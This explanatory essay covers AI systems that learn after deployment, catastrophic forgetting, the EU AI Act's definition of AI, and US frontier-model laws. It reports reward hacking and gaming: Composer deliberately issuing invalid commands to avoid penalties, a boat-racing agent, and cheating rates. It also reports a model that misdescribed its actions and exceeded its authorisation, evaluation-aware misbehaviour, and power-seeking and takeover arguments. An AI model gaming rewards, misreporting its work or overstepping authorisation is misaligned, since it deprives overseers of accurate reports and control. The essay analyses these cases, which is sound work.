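Jain illustrates the training with a simple reward. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the programmer will accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

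$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show nothing when $p$ is lower. The real reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size. The method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new weights and watch how programmers react. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

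The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted almost the same number as before. The model had mainly learned which suggestions to leave out. This helps anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting, but it is a narrower improvement than a reader might assume from the 28% figure.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop that collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline in performance, Cursor releases the new version, as often as every five hours. In trials against the previous model, Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more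 often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned behaviors from the loop that nobody wanted. The model edits code by issuing commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid one. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers had to correct the reward both times. After a month without those corrections, the assistant might have been asking users many questions and editing very little.

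Other companies put people or tests between the experience and the update. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model for food delivery that learns from its own failures in live use. The workflow first checks whether the model or another component caused the failure, and sends faulty components for repair. If the model was at fault, a copy of it is shown what went wrong, and the model is trained to do as well as the copy without that information. Over five rounds, the model's rate of bad cases fell below that of the system it was meant to replace, while user satisfaction rose only to the same level.

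*From Data to Valves* (2026) presents a heating and ventilation controller that keeps training on a building's data. Every night, software scores the exact file that will replace the current version. *What changes after deployment?* (2026) surveys learning on much smaller devices. For example, a pressure sensor that drifts as it ages can learn to compensate from occasional reference measurements, without a technician recalibrating it.

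These cases conflict with *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, which states that nobody yet ships "true online weight updates from user data at scale". Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, which is surely large scale. The claim may hold if "true online" means an update after every interaction, because Cursor collects a batch of interactions before each update. But a system that updates every two hours still learns from use, and so do the recommenders that update every ten minutes.

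### Checking that a system learns

Some products described as learning continually do not learn on their own. RoboticsTomorrow's *MVTec Introduces New Deep Learning Feature* (2025) announces a feature called "Continual Learning" in software that inspects factory goods. When new lamps or a new supplier's parts make the images look different, the customer can quickly retrain the model, typically on five to ten images. The model improves only when people supply these images.

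A rising score can also be misleading evidence of learning. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) audits an agent that converts databases from one company's format to another and stores its experience in a memory. As the memory grew from 0 to 311 entries, the agent's agreement with reference answers rose from 0.141 to 0.155. Until the last of the seven checkpoints, however, the memory held only counter-examples and no verified experience. An agent can learn from counter-examples, so this one may have learned something, but the audit shows that it gained very little, and hardly any of that from the verified experience it was supposed to collect.

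*Learning on the Job* (2026) provides better evidence for learning through records. Its agents had fixed weights but improved by storing the feedback they received in ordinary work. The stored feedback also helped a different model. This again raises Chollet's problem of identifying the learner, because an organisation could own the lessons and give them to whichever model it uses.

Whether most deployed AI fails to learn also depends on whether one counts products, users or decisions. If each product counts once, the medical figures support the claim that most do not learn for medicine, and the usual practice of language-model developers supports it for their models' weights. But this count treats Kuaishou's advertising recommender, which serves more than 400 million people a day, the same as a scanner program in a single hospital. Counting users or decisions would give much more weight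 to recommenders and advertising, where learning from live data is common. The claim is therefore much safer for products than for the AI that people use on their phones in an average hour.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The best-known technical reason for keeping the weights fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task can rapidly lose its ability to do an old one. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* credits McCloskey and Cohen with discovering this in 1989.

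A network with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies its first input by the first weight and its second by the second weight, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. The old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which the network does. The new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, but the network outputs 1.

Training on the new task repeatedly applies the following step, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses to describe forgetting:

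$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta_t)$$

$\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps and $\mathcal{L}_B$ for the error on the new task. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B$ points in the direction that increases this error fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on $\eta$. The formula doesn't include the error on the old task, so nothing prevents that error from growing.

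In the example, only the first weight affects the new answer, so training raises it from 1 to 3. The network then gets the new task right but wrongly outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone never changes the second weight.

Researchers have three main families of remedies, and the same small network shows how they differ.

| Method | Weights | Old task (correct answer 2) | New task (correct answer 3) |
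|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Train on the new task only | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Penalise changes to the weights | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Replay the old task alongside the new one | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Add a weight used only for the new task | 1 and 1, plus 2 | 2 | 3 |

The penalty in the table is as strong as the pressure from the new task, so the network ends up halfway between the two tasks and gets both answers wrong. Real networks do better because many weights matter little to the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from DeepMind, puts the largest penalties on the weights that matter most to that task. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that penalties still tend to fail when new categories keep arriving and the model isn't given a label for the current task.

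Few methods outperform replay, but it requires the developer to keep old data, which takes storage and may conflict with privacy. Adding weights for each new task protects the old tasks completely, but the system has to detect when to use them, and it grows with every task.

Systems that learn by storing notes can have a similar problem. In *Living Context Graphs* (2026), a system that answers questions about company databases stored what it had learned as definitions and reporting conventions. This raised its correct answers on unfamiliar questions from 20 to 53 out of 146. After it also learned from those 146 questions, it correctly answered eight fewer of the 353 questions it had learned from earlier. The quality of the notes mattered more than this small loss. Without a filter on what entered the store, the system got only 29 of the unfamiliar questions right.

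### Attempts to reduce forgetting

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to add weights to a model. A layer of a language model might have a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA keeps these weights fixed and trains two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the original grid. The two thin grids have 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% of the number in the original. Removing the new weights restores the original model exactly. Transformer reports that the method works for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

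Google's Nested Learning changes the model itself. Some parts update quickly in response to new information, while others update slowly and are meant to protect what the model already knows. Google's test model, Hope, did better than standard models on several benchmarks. In one experiment, models learned two rare languages in succession, and those with Hope's design retained much more of the first.

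Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, also thought the results left the problem of forgetting unresolved. Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and Google's benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in a real setting. These are fair criticisms of what Google had shown by then, though forgetting a little less would be useful if the gain holds up in larger models.

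Changing only the kind of training has produced more surprising results. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers it is given, even ones it would almost never have produced itself. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, which mostly strengthens behaviour that was already fairly likely, so less of the model has to change.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained large robot-control models on one task after another with reinforcement learning, and they forgot little without any special protection. Forgetting returned when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning or removed other ingredients, such as the large pretrained model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal workings of a language model with 3 billion weights, but the model adapted to the new task more slowly. Cursor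 uses reinforcement learning on fresh output from its own models, which may be part of why it can update them so often.

Forgetting can also level off over a long series of tasks. *STABLE* (2026) limits how much the weights can change during each task. In one image-recognition run, average forgetting was 4.15% after 10 tasks, 8.63% after 50 and 9.88% after 100. Transformer's claim that forgetting is as inevitable as it was 35 years ago therefore seems too strong, although a hospital would probably not accept a 10% loss on diagnoses its classifier used to get right.

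This is less risky to try in a factory. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations to study models that predict when machines will need maintenance. New configurations kept entering production while old ones continued, so a model had to learn the new configurations without getting worse at the old ones. High-volume factories also generate too much sensor data for the simplest solution, which is to keep all of it and retrain from scratch each time.

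Feuerriegel compared continual-learning methods with ordinary fine-tuning, methods for carrying a model over to new conditions, online learning, and a separate model for each configuration. The continual-learning methods predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these alternatives. The comparison used Bosch's records, so it doesn't establish that a running factory saved 40%, but it is good evidence that forgetting costs money where products keep changing. "Continual learning" here means training a model in stages as data on new configurations arrive, and doesn't imply that the model would notice a new product by itself.

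### Reasons that would remain without forgetting

Even if catastrophic forgetting were solved, some developers might still not let a system learn in use. Transformer warns that if every piece of user feedback changed a chatbot's weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Researchers call such deliberate corruption of training data "poisoning". Better memory would make poisoning worse, because the model would also retain what malicious users taught it. Cursor's experience with broken commands shows that feedback can teach a model the wrong thing even when no user means harm.

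Testing is also harder, because a regulator's evidence about one version may not apply to the next. An average score can hide the difference between versions. If an update made a driving planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, fail 15 scenarios it used to pass and pass 15 it used to fail, its pass rate would stay the same. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to such planners, lists lost and gained scenarios separately. In one run, the planner lost 19 scenarios and gained 4, which a single score would show only as a net loss of 15.

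The European rules on this are much like the American ones. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be. A provider can describe a planned retraining fairly precisely, but not what a system will learn from future patients.

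Customers may want consistency for its own sake. Goodhart says that companies rely on static weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that learns from each user could give two employees different answers to the same question. Mistakes are also harder to investigate when the weights that produced them were in use for only ten minutes. Developers can partly address this by keeping every version. The heating controller's makers give each version a label that they never reuse, and the software won't start if the file doesn't match the expected design. They warn that if the controller restarted from fresh weights without reporting it, it would output noise while appearing to work normally.

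Cost is a weaker reason for not updating deployed models than people sometimes suppose. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a cheaper alternative to retraining a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, which *Transformer* writes is necessary. The developer trains the existing model on new data mixed with a small fraction of the old, and temporarily increases the size of the training steps. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this matched full retraining in models of up to 10 billion weights. The saving doesn't extend to a model that learns separately from each customer, because one set of weights can serve thousands of people at once, and a company that gave each person a different set would lose much of that efficiency. Notes and small LoRA additions are attractive partly because they avoid that loss.

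### The six systems under four definitions

The four definitions classify the six example systems differently. Success in reaching goals and the ability profile both come in degrees, so a "yes" or "no" simplifies them. Wang's and Chollet's definitions both exclude the thermostat, the rule engine, the route optimiser and the classifier. These systems fail Wang's definition because use doesn't change how they work, and Chollet's because people or an earlier training process supplied their skill. Both definitions also exclude a classifier that its makers retrain every spring, since the makers and their training process do the learning.

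The recommender is harder to classify. It meets much of Wang's definition because its weights change with experience, it has limited time, and tastes change in ways it can't foresee. But it accepts only one kind of task, so it isn't open in his sense. By Chollet's standard, it acquires skill in use, but it needs an enormous number of clicks and only gets better at predicting what people will choose.

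The language-model agent counts as adaptive if improvement within a session or through notes is enough. There is a good case that it is, since Wang sets no minimum duration, and the case would be stronger for a model retrained every few hours, as Composer is. The agent does well under Chollet's definition if the released model is treated as the learner, because the best models with fixed weights have mastered unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need. On the ability profile, the agent gets credit for breadth but loses marks for memory, unless a file of notes counts as memory.

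| System | Success in reaching goals | Adaptation (Wang) | Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household thermostat | Barely: it keeps one temperature steady | No: its rule never changes | No: the designer supplied the whole solution | No: it has none of the ten abilities |
| Benefits-eligibility engine | Doubtful: it decides correctly, but its rules explain it better than any goal | No: past cases don't affect the next one | No: staff wrote every rule | No: it only checks conditions and calculates amounts |
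| Delivery-route optimiser | Yes, in one domain: it finds very good routes | No: it searches the same way every day | No: its search method was there from the start | No: planning routes covers very little of the list |
| Medical image classifier | Yes, in one domain: it detects disease in scans | No: it stopped learning before release | No: the training process was the learner | No: it has only part of visual processing |
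| Recommender | Yes, in one domain: it predicts what people will choose | Partly: clicks change its weights, but it takes only one kind of task | Weakly: it learns in use, but from vast experience | No: it is very good at one narrow kind of prediction |
| Language-model agent | Yes, broadly: it succeeds at many kinds of task | Disputed: its behaviour improves through its input and notes, not its weights | Yes for the best models, if the released model is the learner | Partly: it has most of the abilities, but lasting memory is weak or depends on notes |

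## What the law counts as an AI system

A government office in the European Union that runs the benefits-eligibility engine needs to know whether the engine is an "AI system" under the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't need to decide whether the engine is intelligent. If the engine is an AI system, its makers may have to test and document it, and the office may have to supervise it. Otherwise the Act doesn't apply to it, even if it wrongly denies benefits to many people.

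### From the OECD to the AI Act

The definition in Article 3(1) of the Act closely follows one by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets shared policy standards. Its members revised that definition in 2023, partly so that the EU, Japan and others could align with it. The old version described a system that "makes" predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. The OECD explains that a language model like ChatGPT acquires some of its objectives in training, so the new version no longer requires people to define them. The new version also adds "content" to the list of outputs, to cover systems that generate text and images, and replaces "makes" with "infers how to generate".

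OECD members added adaptiveness because some systems, such as recommenders that adjust to a person's tastes, keep changing after release. The OECD calls this a characteristic of "an important group of AI systems", so it evidently didn't think all AI systems have it.

The EU's definition keeps most of the OECD's wording. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the EU's definition into seven elements.

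| Element | Wording in the Act | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based" | It runs on hardware and software, which could include quantum or biological computers |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It has some independence from people, even if they type in all its data |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It can learn in use but doesn't have to |
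| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers wrote its goals into it, or people can deduce them from its behaviour |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers built it with machine learning, or with logic applied to encoded knowledge |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | It produces at least one of these |
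| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Its outputs affect something, such as a robot arm or a flow of data |

Most of these elements exclude very little. An electronic thermostat, for example, is a machine that works without anyone's help towards an explicit objective, and its decisions change the temperature of a room. It falls outside the definition only because it doesn't infer anything in the Commission's sense of the word.

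Adaptiveness doesn't exclude any system from the definition. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes it as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while in use. The Commission points out that the word "may" makes this optional. If the Act had required adaptiveness, the medical image classifier would have fallen outside it, along with most other products with fixed weights, and a company could have avoided the Act by switching off learning before release. Regulators also don't have to decide whether an agent that keeps notes is learning, because the agent is an AI system either way.

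### What "infers" means

The OECD describes inference as something a system does in use. For example, an image classifier infers when it runs a picture's pixels through its network and produces a label. On this reading, nearly any program that computes an answer from its input could count as inferring, especially since the OECD counts rules as a kind of input.

The Commission puts more weight on how developers built the system. It interprets "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, and looks for techniques that let a system derive its own way of producing outputs. Recital 12 lists two kinds of these techniques, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded. Under the recital, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

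This makes the origin of a system's rules important. Suppose an employee at one bank decides that loan applicants should get a score $s$, which the bank then turns into an estimated chance $p$ that they will repay:

$$s = 1 + 0.5 \times \text{years in job} - 2 \times \text{missed payments}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

An applicant with four years in a job and one missed payment has a score of 1 and an estimated chance of 73%. A second bank uses the same formula but gets the numbers 1, 0.5 and −2 by fitting them to its records of past loans, a method called logistic regression. The two programs treat every applicant identically, but the first bank's program is outside the Act because a person defined all of its rules. The second bank's program derived its rules from data.

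Legg and Hutter's measure would give the two programs the same score, while the Act is closer to Sutton's view that it matters how people made a system. A legislator could defend the distinction by saying that an employee who writes a rule knows what it contains, whereas a program can pick up unintended patterns from old loans. That argument is convincing for a network with millions of weights, but less so for a formula with three numbers that anyone can read.

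### Four kinds of excluded software

The Commission says four groups of systems may fall outside the definition because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output by themselves, even though some of them can "infer in a narrow manner".

Aids to mathematical optimisation speed up an established calculation or reduce the computing power it needs. For example, a weather model may use machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds so that the forecast runs faster, and a satellite operator may use it to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission says that such systems don't go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use can be a sign of this. They may adjust themselves, as long as the adjustments improve the computation and not the way the system makes decisions.

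Basic data processing follows fixed instructions that people have written. The Commission's examples include a database that finds everyone who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that shows sales by region without recommending what to sell. The Commission excludes them because they involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage.

Classical heuristics find good approximate answers when finding an exact one would take too long. An example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula, without learning from data. Deep Blue worked broadly like this, so it might not count as an AI system under EU law.

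Simple prediction systems do no better than a basic statistical rule. The Commission's examples include forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and predicting a shop's daily sales from the mean. The bakery program that averages all its past sales would therefore be excluded, even though each new day changes its forecast. The medical image classifier counts as AI, but the images it processes in use do not change it.

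These reasons don't combine into a single test. The Commission excludes the chess program because it didn't learn from data, but the Act explicitly covers logic-based systems that don't learn from data. The Commission also excludes the weather model, even though part of that model learned from data. The Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, found no obvious logic behind the examples and warned that businesses would struggle to tell whether a tool infers only narrowly.

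### Expert systems

An expert system applies the knowledge of human specialists, usually written as rules, to a particular case. The Commission names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, fits that description. But people wrote all of MYCIN's rules, and under Recital 12, systems based solely on such rules shouldn't count as AI. Elsewhere, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the ones it counts as AI.

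The Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may mean to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, regardless of who wrote them. Another way to reconcile the passages is to look at what the rules leave for the program to do. In a system like MYCIN, people supply facts and conditional rules, and a general-purpose inference engine works out which of them to combine for each patient, so nobody wrote down that chain of reasoning in advance. In a simple program, people also wrote down the order in which to check the conditions, and the program only carries out the steps.

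This reading makes sense of most of the text, but it has a strange consequence for the benefits-eligibility engine. One contractor could write the legislation as a long series of if-statements, and another could store the same conditions as separate rules for an inference engine to combine. Both programs would give every applicant the same decision, but only the second would have a strong claim to be an AI system.

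The route optimiser is also hard to classify. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but a program that improves a route by cutting and rejoining it uses a standard heuristic. The exclusion for heuristics is more specific than the general list, so the optimiser probably falls outside the definition. That could change if its owner added a model that learned from data how long each stop takes, because the model would affect which route the program chooses, not just how fast it chooses.

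### The dispute over logistic regression

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected to the guidelines within days of their publication in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression, the second bank's method, falls under the Act, although paragraph 42 seems to imply otherwise. The Commission kept the disputed passages when it formally adopted the guidelines that July.

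According to the Data Protection Report, banks and insurers commonly use linear or logistic regression to score borrowers and price policies, so excluding these methods from the definition of an AI system could put many of their systems outside the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as a significant focus for the financial sector.

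Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, the second exclusion covers software that speeds up and approximates regression, not regression itself. The paragraph's examples also support ICCL, since the weather model and the satellite system both use machine learning to make a calculation more efficient. A bank that scores borrowers has fitted a formula to past cases with known outcomes, rather than sped up a calculation. This is how the Commission describes supervised learning, its first example of an AI technique.

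The paragraph's next sentence is harder to reconcile with ICCL's position. It states that "those models" can infer but do not transcend basic data processing, and this phrase most naturally refers to the regression methods just mentioned. The exclusion for simple prediction could also apply to regression, which is arguably a basic statistical learning rule.

ICCL's own argument relies on paragraph 45, which contrasts improving a system's computation with adjusting its "decision making models". ICCL says that using logistic regression to decide who gets public benefits would involve adjusting those models. But an agency could fit the formula once and never adjust it. The comparison with supervised learning is a better argument for the same conclusion, and together with the paragraph's examples it makes ICCL's reading the more likely one. It would also be odd for legislators to single out credit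 scoring as high-risk and then exempt one of the most common ways of doing it.

ICCL's other two complaints are well founded. Recital 12 says that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission contradicts this by accepting that these models can infer but denying that they go beyond basic data processing. ICCL also thinks it shouldn't matter how long people have used a method. The Data Protection Report suggests that it might matter because the Act targets new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. But the Commission doesn't apply that idea consistently, because it counts early expert systems, which are half a century old, as AI systems.

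The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the new text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that legislators left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

### From AI system to high-risk system

The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, which bans a few practices, requires transparency for some systems and reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" ones. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company first checks whether it has an AI system, and then whether the system's intended purpose makes it high-risk.

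A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, or if its purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives the list's eight areas, which include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* describes exceptions for listed systems with a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task. These exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people.

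The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, has to manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, show that the system meets the requirements and register it in an EU database. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) adds that organisations using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

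The six example systems come out roughly as follows.

| System | AI system under the Act? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Household thermostat | No: its designer wrote its only rule | Not applicable |
| Benefits-eligibility engine | Probably not if it checks conditions in a fixed order; arguable if it uses an inference engine | If it is AI, yes, unless an exception applies |
| Delivery-route optimiser | Probably not: it uses classical heuristics | Unlikely, unless an employer also uses it to judge drivers |
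| Medical image classifier | Yes: the Commission names such systems as an example | Yes, if an outside body has to assess it |
| Recommender | Yes: it learns from data | Usually not: choosing videos isn't on the list |
| Language-model agent | Yes: it runs on a trained model | It depends on the intended purpose |

The recommender is the only one of the six systems whose weights change in use, yet it will usually escape the high-risk rules, while the classifier, which doesn't change, will usually face them. The benefits engine is the most awkward case. The list of high-risk uses covers decisions about who is eligible for public benefits, so whether the engine is subject to heavy duties or none could depend entirely on whether expert systems like it count as AI systems, which is unclear.

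Whether AI in a home appliance is high-risk depends on its use. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that most smart-home appliances will not be high-risk, because a failure causes only discomfort or a bigger bill. But AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, since a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. Two months after the Commission published that draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a "safety function" to exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance. The amended definition still covers any component whose failure endangers people, so the AI in the gas appliance should still count as a safety component.

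A provider's marketing can determine whether a language-model agent counts as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a provider who presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses too. A sentence in the terms of service excluding them isn't enough. A company that turns a general-purpose model into an agent for sifting job applications can itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

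The Act also has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which such agents run. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The developer of a very capable model can therefore have duties even if a particular customer uses it only for a low-risk task such as writing birthday cards.

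### Computing power and revenue in US state laws

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most powerful models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an "artificial intelligence model" in much the same words as the OECD, including inference, but leaves out adaptiveness. The definition has little practical effect because the law's duties depend on much narrower terms.

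A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

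The law covers a model with fixed weights as fully as one that keeps learning, but learning in use could still turn a model into a frontier model. This is because the law counts the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, and then keeps updating it on users' reactions, using 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day. After 100 days the total reaches 10<sup>26</sup>, and the next update makes it a frontier model.

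New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, uses the same thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version identified large developers by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators replaced this with the revenue test, so fewer developers have additional duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that a business doesn't become a developer under the Act merely by buying an ordinary AI application.

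An inspector can check these thresholds much more easily than whether a program "infers". California's legislators evidently cared about this. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The required review doesn't include the definition of an AI model.

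Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but they are rough proxies for what a model can do. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have no duties under either law. The revenue test depends on the developer, so if a start-up and a large company trained identical frontier models, only the large company would have to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe.

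## Whether danger depends on intelligence or on learning

California's and New York's laws apply specifically to the models that took the most computing power to train, because legislators expect the most capable models could do the most damage. Some researchers worry more about systems that keep learning, since such a system can pass its safety tests and then change. But a program that could neither learn nor plan caused some of the worst harm that software has done.

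### A strong search with a flawed measure

The argument that danger comes from pursuing goals starts with the gap between what people want and what they specify. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program looks for the plan that finishes the day's operations earliest. By mistake, it counts a cancelled operation as finished, so one plan in 100,000 gets an excellent score by cancelling the longest operations. A program that tries 100 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A program that tries a million has a 99.995% chance, and will choose the plan because it scores best. The program with the stronger search is more dangerous, though neither program learns.

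Reinforcement learning can find such mistakes too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. It learned this behavior in training, and a copy with fixed weights would keep circling.

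The hospital would notice the cancelled operations on the first day and correct the program. The argument becomes more worrying when a system can prevent the correction. Whatever its long-term goal, a system will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it will usually fail if somebody switches it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this point in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. Nobody would have to give the system a desire for power, because a good enough planner could work out that power would help it reach its goal.

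The argument applies only to a system with a wide choice of actions and enough knowledge of the world to predict what those actions would achieve. Strong search isn't enough, because a delivery-route optimiser has that but can only choose the order of stops, and no order will copy the program to another computer. Language-model agents increasingly have both the range of actions and the knowledge.

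### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain didn't name.

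NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports another improvement, that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. This fits the argument from optimisation, since an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish will reach the limits of what it is allowed to do more often than one that stops early. But the published accounts don't establish that persistence caused the overstepping, and OpenAI may have changed several things in training at once.

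The case is clearer evidence about learning. Astra behaved this way before any customer had used it, so the problem didn't come from learning after release. OpenAI could also act on the results because it tested the same model it would have shipped.

Later results make it harder to say that danger simply rises with the ability to reach goals. The security start-up Gray Swan gave agents chances to pass a check without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, cheated in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, and several less capable models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates above 10%. Developers can evidently make a model both better at its tasks and less inclined to cheat. The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, though. Even at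 GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, an agent with 500 such chances a day would cheat about four times. A very capable agent could also do more harm with one break-in than a weak one could with a thousand faked test results.

A model's goals can also depend on what situation it thinks it is in. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated inventively on graded tasks, but it still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" when someone tried to persuade it. The researchers could get it to do such things when they added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made the grader visible. A yes-or-no answer about whether this model has a dangerous goal would therefore leave out the circumstances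 in which it is dangerous.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback, gave a much starker warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the text of which appears in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military.

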